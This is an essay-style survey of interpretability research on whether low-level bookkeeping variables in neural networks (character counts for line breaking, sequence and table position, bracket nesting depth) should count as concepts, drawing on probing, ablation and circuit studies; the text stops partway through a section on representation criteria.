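# Whether low-level bookkeeping variables in neural networks should count as concepts

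## The question and what is needed to judge it

A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Much of the text it learns from, such as source code, email archives, court rulings and scanned articles, has lines of limited width. To continue such text well, the model has to break each line in the right place, which requires a running count of the characters already on the line. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found such a count inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, the AI company Anthropic. When they altered the count, the model's line breaks changed.

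Their finding is fairly clear, but it is unclear whether to call it a concept. One could say that the model has a concept of line length, much as a typist does. One could also say that the count is part of the machinery the model uses to write, and is no more a concept than the control that moves a reader's eyes along a line of print.

Text-processing networks track other quantities of this kind, such as the position in a sequence or the depth of nested brackets. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, traces the discovery of neurons for line length, quotation marks and brackets to work from 2015 and 2016 on an older type of network. We can call such a quantity a *bookkeeping variable*, meaning an internal quantity that a network keeps up to date to produce well-formed output. The name leaves open whether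 the quantity is a concept, though it sounds a little dismissive.

### The parts of the model and the tools for studying them

Software cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and the model receives each one as an integer. The integer for "aluminum" does not show that the word has eight letters, and nothing in the input marks the right-hand margin. A model that counts characters must have learned the lengths of its tokens in training, and it has to infer the margin from the preceding lines.

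Claude and most other current language models are *transformers*, networks that pass the tokens through a stack of layers. At each token position a transformer keeps one long vector of numbers, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads from and adds to. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez and colleagues write the update at layer ℓ as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

where attention brings in information from other positions and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms what is already at this one. The vector at any depth is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added since. That makes it the natural place to look for a line count, and in Claude 3.5 Haiku a good estimate of the count is there after the first couple of layers.

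A *feature* is a direction in the network's activations (the numbers it computes on a given input) that becomes active when the input or output has a recognisable property. Gurnee and colleagues found ten features for the line count, each active over a range of counts, rather than a single direction. At the last word of their main example, two were active together, one covering roughly 35 to 55 characters and the other 45 to 65. The ten features lie along a curve that twists through about six dimensions, and each position on the curve corresponds to a count. Such a curve is called a *feature manifold*.

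Finding features takes work because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, still a hypothesis, is that networks pack more features into their activations than the activations have dimensions. Researchers therefore train an auxiliary network to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions drawn from a very long list, a *sparse dictionary*. The dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had ten million entries, none of them labeled. Gurnee and colleagues at first could not tell apart dozens of features related to line breaks. The roles became clear only when they ran the model on prose they had wrapped themselves, at known widths from 15 to 150 characters, and they chose the name "character count" to describe what those features do.

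A *probe* is a simple classifier or regression trained to read a quantity from a network's activations. A linear probe on the residual stream recovered the line count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. The score shows that the information is present, but a probe can recover information that the network never uses. The score is also little evidence of how the network represents the count. Gurnee and colleagues point out that their linear probe succeeded even though the model represents the count along a curve.

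*Interventions* go further. The experimenter changes or deletes part of the activations and looks at what happens to the output. Deletion goes by the name of *ablation*, and when Gurnee and colleagues ablated the dimensions that carry the count, the model's predictions got much worse only where the next token should have been a line break. They also substituted one count for another. Their main example ended on a line of 42 characters. At the last two tokens, in three neighbouring early layers, they subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average activation for some other count c:

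a(patched) = a(original) − μ(true count) + μ(c)

Varying c over a range of values changed whether the model broke the line, even when the changes were confined to the six dimensions of the curve.

### Two views of the count

On the first view, the count helps to explain what the model does but isn't something the model thinks. Similarly, part of a reader's visual system works out where the eyes should land next while the reader thinks about the plot. Philosophers call such a state *subpersonal*, meaning that it belongs to a part of the system and not to the system as a thinker. People who hold this view generally think a concept requires more than a reliable internal signal. On their account, a thinker who has a concept can combine it with others, apply it to new subjects and draw conclusions with it. The count, as far as the line-breaking experiments show, affects only one narrow decision.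 Gurnee and colleagues offer a human comparison that also supports this view. Someone writing a birthday card sees the space run out and starts a new line, almost without awareness, and nobody would say the writer was thinking about the number of characters.

The opposing view starts from how much the count abstracts. Two lines of 42 characters may have no word in common, one from a court ruling and one from a program, and the network still puts them in nearly the same place on its curve, even though the input doesn't state the count. Beckmann and Queloz argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that a learned feature acts as a "conceptual unifier", which groups disparate inputs under an abstraction that is useful for the task. They expect that some features will match no human concept, and they note that many concern the production of text itself,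 such as a feature for refusing to answer. Their examples don't include line length, but it would be hard to exclude on their terms. A defender of this view can add that line length is a fact about the world for a system whose surroundings consist of text, even if it seems minor to people, who live among objects.

Someone can accept the experimental results and hold either view. The disagreement is partly about what a concept is, which no experiment on Claude can settle, and partly about the empirical question of whether the model can use the count for anything besides breaking lines. This second question matters a great deal, because even a demanding account of concepts might include the count if the model could report it, compare it and calculate with it.

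Whether a character counter is a concept matters because the usual evidence that models think in human concepts is a catalogue of features with human labels. If bookkeeping variables are concepts, the catalogue is long, but very little is required for a model to have concepts, since a network that can wrap text already has several. If they are not, much of the catalogue has no direct bearing on thinking. Anthropic's July 2026 paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, presents evidence that a small part of the activations, the J-space, holds what the model can report and reason with. Only a small fraction of dictionary features line up with the J-space, and low-level syntactic and bookkeeping features dominate the rest.

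### How researchers use the word "concept"

The same paper appears to contradict the one from the year before. In 2025, Gurnee and colleagues described features that represent "different concepts [the model] needs to track". The 2026 paper puts the length of a line in characters under "low-level bookkeeping".

The difference is smaller in context. The 2025 phrase introduces a summary of the algorithm, in which the model estimates the current count and the line width, uses them to calculate the number of characters remaining, and compares this with the length of the next word. The paper uses "concepts" in passing for these quantities and doesn't argue that they are concepts. Its main vocabulary comes from perception. It calls the task "perceptual", describes the early layers as responsible for "seeing" the input, and compares the count features to place cells, neurons in mammals that fire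 when the animal is at a particular location. It also distinguishes the counts from the "semantic" circuits that choose the next word. So the paper already contains most of what an advocate of the machinery view would want to quote.

The 2026 passage is consistent with line length being a concept. The sentence before it describes a model's internal states as composed of representations of "specific concepts", and the passage sorts these representations on a scale from low-level bookkeeping, such as line length and the part of speech of the current word, to "higher-level abstractions" such as the Golden Gate Bridge, desperation, or the awareness of being in an evaluation. Read literally, the line count is both bookkeeping and a representation of a concept. Elsewhere, the paper uses "concept" more narrowly, for the unspoken words in the J-space that name what the model is "currently reasoning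 with". The line count is normally absent from these, though it appears when a question calls for it. The 2026 passage differs from the earlier one mostly in emphasis. The two passages don't define "concept" or establish whether Anthropic considers line length to be one.

Definitions elsewhere in the field disagree. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified across different contexts, even if it has no natural description in human terms. The line count qualifies because of how the network reuses information. Yet a page later they use "feature" for any model representation that corresponds to a *human-interpretable* concept, which would leave concepts that have no natural human description without features to represent them. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines a concept as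 a human-understandable description of a pattern that the model has learned, which can be as simple as words beginning with "anti-". The line count qualifies here too, but because people are able to describe it. A count with no convenient English name would be a concept only under Barez and colleagues' definition.

The word "feature" is also ambiguous. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several objects that go by the name, including directions in activation space, entries in a sparse dictionary and components of circuits, and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Gurnee and colleagues, for example, describe the line count in four ways, as ten dictionary features, a six-dimensional subspace, a curve within that subspace, and 150 probes, one for each possible count. They regard these as complementary views of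 one object. But someone who asks whether "the line-length feature" is a concept should say whether they mean one of the ten features, which represents only a rough range, or the whole curve, which represents the count.

### Three questions that need separate answers

Much of the confusion comes from running together three questions:

- Does the network represent the quantity?
- Is the quantity a concept for the network?
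- Do humans have the same concept, and do they use it for the same task?

The 2025 phrase shows how easily this happens. "Represent" makes a claim about representation, "concepts" seems to add a claim about the network's concepts, and plain English labels such as "characters remaining" suggest that we share those concepts. The paper's experiments support only the claim about representation.

A network can represent a quantity without that quantity being one of its concepts. The machinery view holds this about the line count, and the view is coherent even if it turns out to be wrong. A network might also have concepts that humans lack. Barez and colleagues explicitly allow for this, and add that researchers have hardly begun to study such cases because most work looks for concepts that people readily understand.

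People can describe a feature using a concept that the network itself lacks. An eye does not have the concept of a millimetre just because a physiologist can measure its pupil in millimetres. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), an analysis of how far one can trust feature labels, argues that besides describing a language model's feature in human terms, one must show that it functions in the computation in ways analogous to how people use the concept. The paper takes its standard from Freiesleben, who requires that a feature be active alongside a concept and also take over the concept's functional role. This standard is sensible for testing whether a model shares a *human* concept, but it would be too strict for testing whether the model has a concept at all, because it rules out non-human concepts from the start.

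For line length, the comparison with humans gives a mixed result even before any further experiment. People clearly have the concept of a number of characters per line, since programmers argue about limits of 80 and typesetters work with such figures. But someone writing a birthday card judges the remaining space by eye instead of counting characters. The model appears to judge it by counting them, which means tracking a quantity that people understand but seldom use.

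Judging a particular variable takes several steps. The first is to understand the mechanism, since it is hard to classify a count without knowing its inputs and which parts of the network use it. The second is to check that the network represents this quantity and not something correlated with it. One can then apply the strict accounts of concepts, along with the comparison with eye movements that gives them much of their appeal, and then the permissive accounts. Experiments on whether the model can report the count and reason with it are relevant to both kinds of account. Little can be said about whether models think in human terms until these steps are done.

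## How networks track line length, position and nesting depth

The line count in Claude 3.5 Haiku is the best understood of these variables. In one example, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a short text about metals, with two finished lines of 49 and 47 characters and a third that stops after 42, at the words "also called". The obvious next word is "aluminum", which takes ten characters with the space before it and the full stop after it. The text is 50 characters wide, so only eight remain and the correct continuation is a line break. In a companion text the element is tin, which brings the line to 46 characters, so the line can continue.

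The prompt doesn't include the line width, which is 50, and the two finished lines only narrow it to between 49 and 52. The first line has 49 characters, and the next word, "the", would have brought it to 53. "Aluminum" and its full stop would fit exactly at a width of 52 but not at 49, 50 or 51, so the model needs to estimate the width as well as count characters. It gave the line break a probability of 0.79.

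### From token lengths to a count

The count begins with the number of characters in each token, which the token's starting vector already carries information about. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the starting vectors of all tokens of each length from 1 to 14 characters, and the averages lay roughly on a circle.

Attention heads then add up the lengths. An attention head is a small unit that, at each token position, spreads a total weight of one over the tokens so far and copies in a weighted average of what it finds there. Gurnee and colleagues describe a toy version of a head that counts. By default it puts all its weight on the last line break, which contributes nothing to the output. Each token since then takes over a fixed share α of the weight and contributes its own length ℓ. After j tokens the output is

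α × (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓⱼ)

which is proportional to the number of characters on the line. The scheme stops working after 1/α tokens, when the line break has no weight left to give up.

Each real head gives only a rough estimate of the character count. One first-layer head keeps its attention on the line break for about four tokens, during which its output to the residual stream indicates a count between 5 and 20 characters. Once its attention has moved entirely to other tokens, its output indicates about 40 characters, since the line then has about eight tokens of about five characters each, including spaces. The head adjusts this estimate down if the tokens it attends to are short and up if they are long. Other heads move their attention off the line break at different points, so the sum of their outputs distinguishes many more counts than any one head can. Five first-layer heads together predict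 the count with an R² of 0.93. Second-layer heads refine the first layer's estimate, and eleven heads across the two layers reach 0.97. Gurnee and colleagues left the MLPs out of this analysis because attention affects the count about four times as much.

The model estimates the character count, largely from the number of tokens and their typical length. Probes trained to pick out the count from 150 possible values have a root mean square error of 5 characters, which is often enough to change whether a word fits on the line. The linear probe's R² of 0.985 is consistent with this, because with counts of up to 150 it still leaves an error of four or five characters.

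The count lies on a curve in six dimensions, which capture 95% of the variation among the average activations for the 150 counts. The curve bends through several dimensions because, along a single direction, the model would have to place neighbouring counts very close together or use enormous values for the high ones. Bending keeps neighbours apart while all the vectors stay at similar lengths. The ten features cover longer stretches of the curve at higher counts, so the model distinguishes 20 from 25 more sharply than 120 from 125.

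### From the count to a line break

The model also represents the line width, using a separate set of features that encode, at each line break, the length of the line that has just ended. Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call *boundary heads* compare this width with the current count to compute how much room is left.

An attention head puts more weight on an earlier token when the query vector it computes at the current position better matches the key vector it computes at the earlier one. In the residual stream, the directions for the current count and the line width match poorly. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, reaches only about 0.25. The weights of a boundary head rotate the two curves these directions trace so that they line up almost perfectly, but with a small offset. Because of the offset, a count i best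 matches a width k slightly larger than i, so the head attends to the previous line break just when the current line is nearly full. The same head works for any width because the rotation moves the whole curve.

A single boundary head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, because its output is similar in both cases. The model uses about three such heads per layer, each with its own offset, and the sum of their outputs separates all the relevant values. About a third of the way through the network, this produces a set of features for the number of characters remaining. Gurnee and colleagues didn't establish how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one width. It may use the longest line or a running average. The difference doesn't matter in the aluminum text, where the longest line would leave 49 − 42 = 7 characters and the latest line 47 − 42 = 5, both too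 few for the word, which needs ten.

Late in the network, the model combines the number of characters remaining on the line with the length of the likely next word. It should break the line when the word is longer than the remaining space. The two quantities vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so one flat boundary can separate the pairs that fit from those that don't. On real text, Gurnee and colleagues found that such a boundary distinguished line breaks from other tokens with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the aluminum text, the most influential feature was one that is active when the next word would exceed the line limit. Its two largest inputs were a feature for saying "aluminum" and one for approaching the line limit.

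The model also appears to use the length of a finished line to help predict the next word. If a line ended twelve characters short of the limit, the next word must have at least twelve letters, or it would have fitted. Gurnee and colleagues found features that track how much room was left on a line after it ended, and they suggest that the model uses them for this purpose. They don't report interventions on these features, so the evidence for this use is weaker than the evidence for line breaking.

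### Interventions and a visual illusion

The evidence that the model uses the count to break lines comes mainly from deleting the count and replacing it. Deleting it in a single early layer harmed little besides the prediction of line breaks. Gurnee and colleagues also deleted a random subspace of the same size, which did much less harm. A general problem with such experiments is that a subspace may hold other information too. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it less likely here, because the count is active on nearly every token and leaves little room for anything else.

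Replacing the count is a more specific test, since the model still has a count, but the wrong one. In the aluminum text, the substituted count for "also" was always six characters behind the one for "called", which kept the two consistent, and the model's decision changed with them. Gurnee and colleagues then repeated both experiments on the number of characters remaining, which occupies only two dimensions, and got similar results. This makes the case for the mechanism much stronger, because they could change the decision at two stages of the computation.

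Gurnee and colleagues also used their knowledge of the mechanism to mislead the model by changing the text rather than editing its activations directly. At a line break, some of the counting heads normally put their attention weight on the previous line break. In a *git diff*, a standard format for recording changes to files, they instead put it on @@, a delimiter from which it can make sense to start counting. The researchers inserted @@ into the aluminum text while keeping the line length the same. The heads moved part of their weight to the @@, and the model no longer predicted the line break correctly.

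As a control, they inserted 180 different two-character sequences at the same positions. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately, and it usually remained the top prediction. A few disrupted the prediction much more, and most of these were delimiters or came from code, such as >> and }}. The more a sequence drew attention away from its usual place in the counting heads, the more it tended to disrupt the prediction. The effect is therefore fairly specific to the counting mechanism, though this evidence is a correlation across sequences.

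The @@ illusion works in much the same way when the model has to choose the shorter of two lines in a multiple-choice question, whatever the order of the options. The model seemed to measure the line from the @@ onwards, because it chose the other line as shorter when the text after the @@ was longer than that line. This suggests that the heads that count for line breaking also contribute to explicit judgements of length, so the count may be less confined to one task than the other experiments imply. But Gurnee and colleagues report only the model's answers on this task and did not replace the count, so the shared mechanism is an inference. Separate experiments are needed to test whether the model can report the count and reason with it.

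### Looking for the same curve in open models

Outsiders can't inspect Claude's activations, so independent checks have to use models whose weights are public. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), researchers at T-Tech repeated part of the study on models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They took 1,000 web documents without line breaks, wrapped them at 150 characters and checked whether each model predicted the breaks.

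Gemma-2 models got between 71% and 78% of the line breaks right, while the GPT-2 models got between 12% and 20%. T-Tech attributes the difference mostly to training data and how much formatted text it contains. Model size doesn't explain the gap, since Pythia-410m reached 64%, far above the much larger GPT-2-XL.

Linear probes could read the character count from most of these models, though less well than from Claude. The best R² was 0.87 for Gemma-2-9B, 0.85 for Qwen3-8B, 0.79 for Llama 3.1-8B and 0.36 for GPT-2. In the models with higher R², the average activations for successive counts lay along a smooth curve. Individual features from sparse dictionaries were active over limited ranges of counts. One feature in Llama peaked near 62 characters, and one in Gemma-2 peaked near 69. Another group, using different tools, therefore found the main elements of the Claude result.

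The open models differed from Claude in two ways. Claude had a good estimate of the count after the first couple of layers, but in the open models the layer with the best estimate was never one of the first two, and in one model it was as late as layer 18. The curve was also simpler in the open models, where three dimensions captured at least 94% of the variation in every model except GPT-2. Claude needed six dimensions to reach 95%.

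It isn't clear how much these differences reflect the models themselves. Gurnee and colleagues wrapped their text at many widths, from 15 to 150 characters, and T-Tech used only 150. With one fixed width, the number of characters remaining is always 150 minus the count, so a probe that reads one can also read the other. In Claude, the features for remaining characters appear later than the count does, and if the open models are similar, the fixed width could have pushed T-Tech's best layers deeper. It also makes the shape hard to interpret. In three of the stronger models, the curve completes about one turn every 155 characters, close to the line width. Running the same models on text wrapped at, say, 80 characters would show whether the length of a turn depends on the line width.

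T-Tech didn't intervene on the activations and describes its probe results as correlational. Its study is good evidence that other models represent something very similar to the line count, but doesn't show whether they use that representation the way Claude does.

### Cells that count in recurrent networks

Researchers had found a line counter ten years before the Claude study, in a much simpler form. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained networks to predict text one character at a time, some on *War and Peace* and some on the source code of the Linux kernel. Their networks were of a type called LSTM (long short-term memory). An LSTM reads the text in order and carries a set of memory cells from one character to the next. Each cell c follows the rule

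c(t) = f × c(t−1) + i × g

where t is the current step. The forget gate f, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old value survives. The input gate i, also between 0 and 1, sets how much of the new value g, between −1 and 1, the cell takes in. The network computes f, i and g afresh at every step from the current character and its own previous state.

This rule makes counting easy. One of the cells that Karpathy and colleagues found takes a high value at the start of a line and decays slowly with each character until the next line break. They don't give its gate values, but such a cell is simple to construct. With f fixed at 0.98 and no new input, a cell that starts at 1 falls to about 0.43 after 42 characters. Each count produces a different value, so a single number is enough to store it. The network's task was simpler than Claude's, since its input came one character at a time and it didn't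 have to account for token lengths.

Other cells were active inside quotation marks, inside comments, or inside the parentheses after an "if" in source code. One responded more strongly the more deeply a block of code was indented. The quotation cell kept track of a passage of about 230 characters, although the training procedure passed error signals back over only 100. Karpathy and colleagues suppose that the cell first learned from shorter quotations and then generalised to longer ones. This suggests that it tracks quotation itself. But all of this evidence comes from observing the cells while the network reads. Karpathy and colleagues don't report changing the line-length cell to see whether the line breaks moved. Gurnee and colleagues later did that experiment with a language model's line count.

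An LSTM stores a count and updates it with each character, whereas a transformer has no stored count, so its attention heads recompute it at every token from the preceding tokens. The count in Claude therefore depends on which tokens the heads attend to, and a misplaced delimiter can disrupt it.

### Position counters

The simplest position counter gives a token's place in the sequence. Some transformers don't need to compute this. GPT-2, for example, adds a learned vector that depends only on position to each token's starting vector. Gurnee and colleagues note that work from 2023 had found that these position vectors form a helix, with ripples like those of Claude's character count. Other researchers had found neurons and dictionary features that respond to a token's absolute position.

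A sequence position that comes with the input is a borderline case of a bookkeeping variable, since the network doesn't compute it. It is also of limited use for layout because tokens vary in length. A token has about 4.5 characters on average, so ten tokens usually make about 45 characters, but they could easily make 30 or 60. To break lines, the model needs the number of characters since the last break. This count is like a sequence position, but it is measured in characters instead of tokens and restarts at each line break.

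Recurrent networks can learn to track position even when the input doesn't encode it. In *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019) trained LSTMs to recognise bracket languages and found that some units had also learned to count the length of the input. They note that others had seen the same behaviour in translation systems.

A table cell's row and column help predict its contents, since one column may contain names and the next one prices. Gurnee and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on 20 Markdown tables, which are plain text with vertical bars between cells, and found one family of features for the row number and another for the column number. On larger tables, they trained probes to predict the row or column number. The directions of these probes formed a curve that resembles the seam of a baseball, with ripples like those of the character count.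 These findings appear in an appendix and were not tested with interventions, so they establish much less than the line-breaking experiments do.

Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, tested how far the pattern extends by studying table position, bracket depth, indentation and the size of numbers in two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B. The representation formed a clean one-dimensional curve, with features active over successive ranges, when the model could work out the quantity from the local token's identity. When the model had to combine information from several positions or extract it from meaning, the representation had more dimensions or no coherent shape.

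This result limits what one can conclude from Claude's line count, which lies on a clean curve even though it also combines information from many positions. The difference may arise because line breaking is unusually common in training data and the model does it well. One shouldn't expect every bookkeeping variable to have a tidy geometry. Models also differ in how they handle the same quantity. For indentation, the rotation in attention heads was four to ten times as strong in Qwen3-4B as in the Gemma models. The heads responsible kept the indentation levels largely in order, with a rank correlation of at least 0.77, but the corresponding heads for the size of numbers did not, with a correlation of at most 0.23.

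Bassi and Tomar also used activation patching, which copies activations from one input into the processing of another. They report that the relevant subspaces carried information that mattered for the task in every setting, including those where the curve was poor. So a variable can affect the output even if its representation looks disorderly.

### Nesting depth

Nesting depth is the number of brackets that have opened and not yet closed. The rule for updating it is

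d(t) = d(t−1) + 1 for an opening bracket  
d(t) = d(t−1) − 1 for a closing bracket  
d(t) = d(t−1) for anything else

with d starting at 0. An LSTM cell can follow this rule if its forget gate stays at 1, its input gate at 1, and the new value g is close to +1 for an opening bracket, −1 for a closing one and 0 otherwise. Karpathy and colleagues did find cells whose forget gates were almost always near 1, and they describe these as "nearly perfect integrators", although they don't say that any particular one counts brackets.

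To study depth under controlled conditions, researchers train small networks on artificial languages made only of brackets. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) uses the language Dyck-(k, m), which contains all balanced strings with k types of bracket and a maximum depth of m. Its example is the string `([{}])`:

| Token | ( | [ | { | } | ] | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
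| Change in depth | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Latest bracket still open | ( | [ | { | [ | ( | none |

Depth alone determines whether a closing bracket is possible and whether the string may end, but not which closing bracket should come next. For that, a network needs the last row of the table, and to keep this up to date it has to store the whole sequence of open brackets. Computer scientists call such a memory a *stack*.

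Counting can't replace the stack when different types of bracket have to nest properly. The string `([)]` is wrong, because the round bracket closes while the square one inside it is still open. But a network with one counter for round brackets and another for square ones would accept it. The round counter goes 1, 1, 0, 0 and the square counter 0, 1, 1, 0, so neither falls below zero and both end there. Suzgun and colleagues found this limit in trained LSTMs. The networks learned to count in Dyck-1, which has one type of bracket, and in *shuffle* languages, where several types each have to balance but may overlap. For a shuffle language with six types, the memory cells behaved like six separate counters. On Dyck-2, which has two types that must nest properly, the network seemed to use a complicated counting strategy and failed.

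Tracking nesting depth is evidence that a network has abstracted from the particular brackets and the text between them, but not that it represents which bracket matches which.

As with line length, early evidence for depth tracking came from looking at activations. *LSTMVis* (2016), which presents a tool for exploring the internal states of LSTMs, has an example with parentheses nested up to four deep. The states changed mostly at parentheses. When the user selected a passage at depth four, the tool showed several states that were active throughout it. Other passages in which the same states were active were also at depth four.

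#### Deleting depth from a transformer

More recently, Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, trained linear probes to read the depth at each token of a bracket language from a transformer's internal vectors. Singh then extracted a single principal direction for depth from the probe. Intervening on that direction almost completely destroyed the model's accuracy at predicting sequences, and Singh concludes that the representation is causally necessary for the model's computation.

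That conclusion may be too strong. Another paper, *Refit the Probe* (2026), is subtitled "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test", and there are two good reasons to agree. The direction a probe finds may carry other information besides depth, and losing that information could cause the collapse. The network may also encode depth along other directions that the probe didn't need, which can be checked by training a new probe after the deletion. A collapse shows that the direction matters, but substituting one depth for another and getting the behaviour appropriate to the new depth would be better evidence that it matters *as depth*.

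Depth is also harder to measure in real code than in artificial languages. *Refit the Probe* reports probes for bracket depth on Python functions in two small models, the transformer Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, a newer type of recurrent network. At the input layer, before the network had done any processing, the probes were already right 86% of the time for Pythia and 82% for Mamba. Most brackets in ordinary code are shallowly nested, so guessing a low depth is usually right. A more informative measure is the layer at which each model's probes come within one percentage point of their best score. This happens about halfway through Pythia's layers (55%) and much later in Mamba's (83%). The order was the same on artificial bracket strings, which suggests that the transformer assembles the depth earlier.

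#### A complete circuit for a small depth tracker

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) gives the most complete account of a depth tracker in a transformer. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, trained small transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, so a researcher can trace a computation by hand. In one test, the model has to close a list with one square bracket if the list is flat and two if it is nested.

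The circuit works in three steps. First, the token for an opening square bracket activates a bracket detector. Next, an attention head puts equal weight on all the tokens so far and so takes the average of the detector over the text. If the detector b is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, the result after n tokens is

depth signal = (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ) / n

The head writes this number into a single channel of the residual stream. A head in a later layer then applies a threshold to it. If the number is above the threshold, the model closes two brackets, and otherwise it closes one.

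The average causes a problem because the signal depends on text length as well as the number of brackets. Suppose a flat list and a nested one are each ten tokens long. Their signals are 0.1 and 0.2, and a threshold of 0.15 tells them apart. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its signal falls to 0.05 and the circuit misclassifies it as flat. Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and then found it in the full model, which often failed to close longer nested lists correctly. Similarly capable transformers with ordinary, dense weights were susceptible too. They probably do something at least partly similar, though this doesn't prove that they use the same circuit.

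The signal that Gao and colleagues call "nesting depth" is closer to the density of opening brackets. The name is accurate on their test lists, where that density correlates with depth. But in the circuit as they describe it, closing brackets subtract nothing, so the signal doesn't follow the update rule for depth. For example, a list that contains three short, closed inner lists has as many opening brackets as a list nested four deep.

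The causal evidence for the circuits in these sparse models is still very good. Gao and colleagues froze every part of the network outside the circuit at its average activation, and performance on the task held up. When they froze only the circuit, performance dropped severely. They also checked their descriptions of individual parts by patching activations. They showed that the model relies on this signal to close lists, but in a network built to be easy to understand. Bassi and Tomar used patching to study bracket depth in ordinary language models, but they didn't provide a circuit of comparable detail.

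The line count is the only one of these variables for which researchers have traced the whole computation in a large commercial model and changed its result by substitution. The table compares it with the others.

| Variable | What the network tracks | How it encodes it | What reads it | Causal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line length | Characters since the last line break | In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a curve in six dimensions that ten features cover; in a 2015 LSTM, one slowly decaying cell | Boundary heads, which compare it with the line width | Strong for Claude: Gurnee and colleagues deleted and replaced the count and changed the line breaks. Only correlational in the open models that T-Tech studied and in the LSTM |
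| Position | Place in the sequence, or the row and column of a table | Position vectors on a helix in GPT-2; rippled curves for rows and columns in Claude | Not traced in detail; row and column should help to predict what a cell contains | Moderate for table position, from the patching by Bassi and Tomar; none for Claude's row and column features |
| Nesting depth | Brackets opened and not yet closed, or a quantity that goes along with this | Cell values in LSTMs; one channel of the residual stream in a sparse transformer | In the sparse transformer, an attention head that applies a threshold and decides how many brackets to close | Strong in the small models of Gao and colleagues; suggestive in Singh's deletion experiment; moderate in ordinary language models |

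## Checking that the variable is represented and what it stands for

A concept has to be a concept *of* something, so a state that represents nothing can't be one. Philosophers distinguish a representation's *vehicle*, the physical or numerical state that does the representing, from its *content*, which is what it stands for. On a street map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the streets are the content. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the vehicle of the line count is a position on the curve that Gurnee and colleagues found in the residual stream. The obvious candidate for its content is the number of characters since the last line break.

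The word "feature" blurs the distinction between vehicle and content. A blog post on the philosophy of representation, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, gives examples from a 2020 paper on image networks. That paper describes features as connected by weights, which places them inside the network, but it also mentions neurons for "dog related features", which are in the picture. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that separating vehicle from content gives researchers two questions: what a model represents, and which part of the model does the representing. Gurnee and colleagues answered the second question in great detail for the line count, but they could be right about the curve's shape and still be wrong about what it stands for.

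### Harding's conditions

Machine-learning researchers often call any intermediate activation a representation. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses the word for something that helps to explain behaviour: if the system hadn't represented the property, it would have failed at the task. She takes three conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science:

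- *Information*: the pattern of activations carries information about the property.
- *Use*: the system uses that information to perform the task.
- *Misrepresentation*: an activation can, at least in principle, misrepresent the property on some input.

Harding regards these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not a strict definition. She also limits them to subpersonal representations, so someone who considers the line count mere machinery can agree that it meets all three.

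Harding measures information about a property Z in the activations h as

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before one looks at the activations and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the 150 possible line counts were equally common, the initial uncertainty would be log₂ 150, or about 7.2 bits. A root mean square error of 5 characters, which is what the probes on Claude achieved, leaves at most about 4.4 bits. The activations would then carry at least 2.8 bits, enough to sort lines into about seven equally common ranges.

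The Information condition is easy to meet. Activations preserve most of what was in the input, so a flexible enough probe can compute a property that the network itself never computes. Researchers guard against this by training the same kind of probe on scrambled labels. If it can still learn them, it is probably memorising. A probe's score also depends on the choice of probe and its training data, as Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) explains. Even a perfect score shows only a correlation, which doesn't establish that the network uses the information. The evidence on line length in open models and in the 2015 LSTM meets only the Information condition, so it is still an open question whether those networks represent line length in Harding's sense.

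To test Use, Harding proposes removing information about one property while leaving information about others roughly intact. If the model uses that information, its output should get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing information about grammatical number changes this to 50% each, the model was using that information. If it changes to 99% "was" and 1% "were", the experimenter has interfered with something else.

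Claude's line count does well on this test, because deleting it mainly harmed the prediction of line breaks, which should depend on it. The model's other predictions would also have got worse if the deletion had removed much unrelated information. However, they can't be used to detect the loss of other information that matters only for line breaks. If the state carried nearness to the margin instead of a count, deleting it would have much the same effect.

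A state misrepresents a property, rather than just lacking information about it, when it leads the rest of the system to process the input as if the input had a property it lacks. Harding's test is to correct the state and see whether the output improves. Her example is a model that wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. If changing the activations to indicate a noun makes the model accept the sentence, the model had misrepresented the word.

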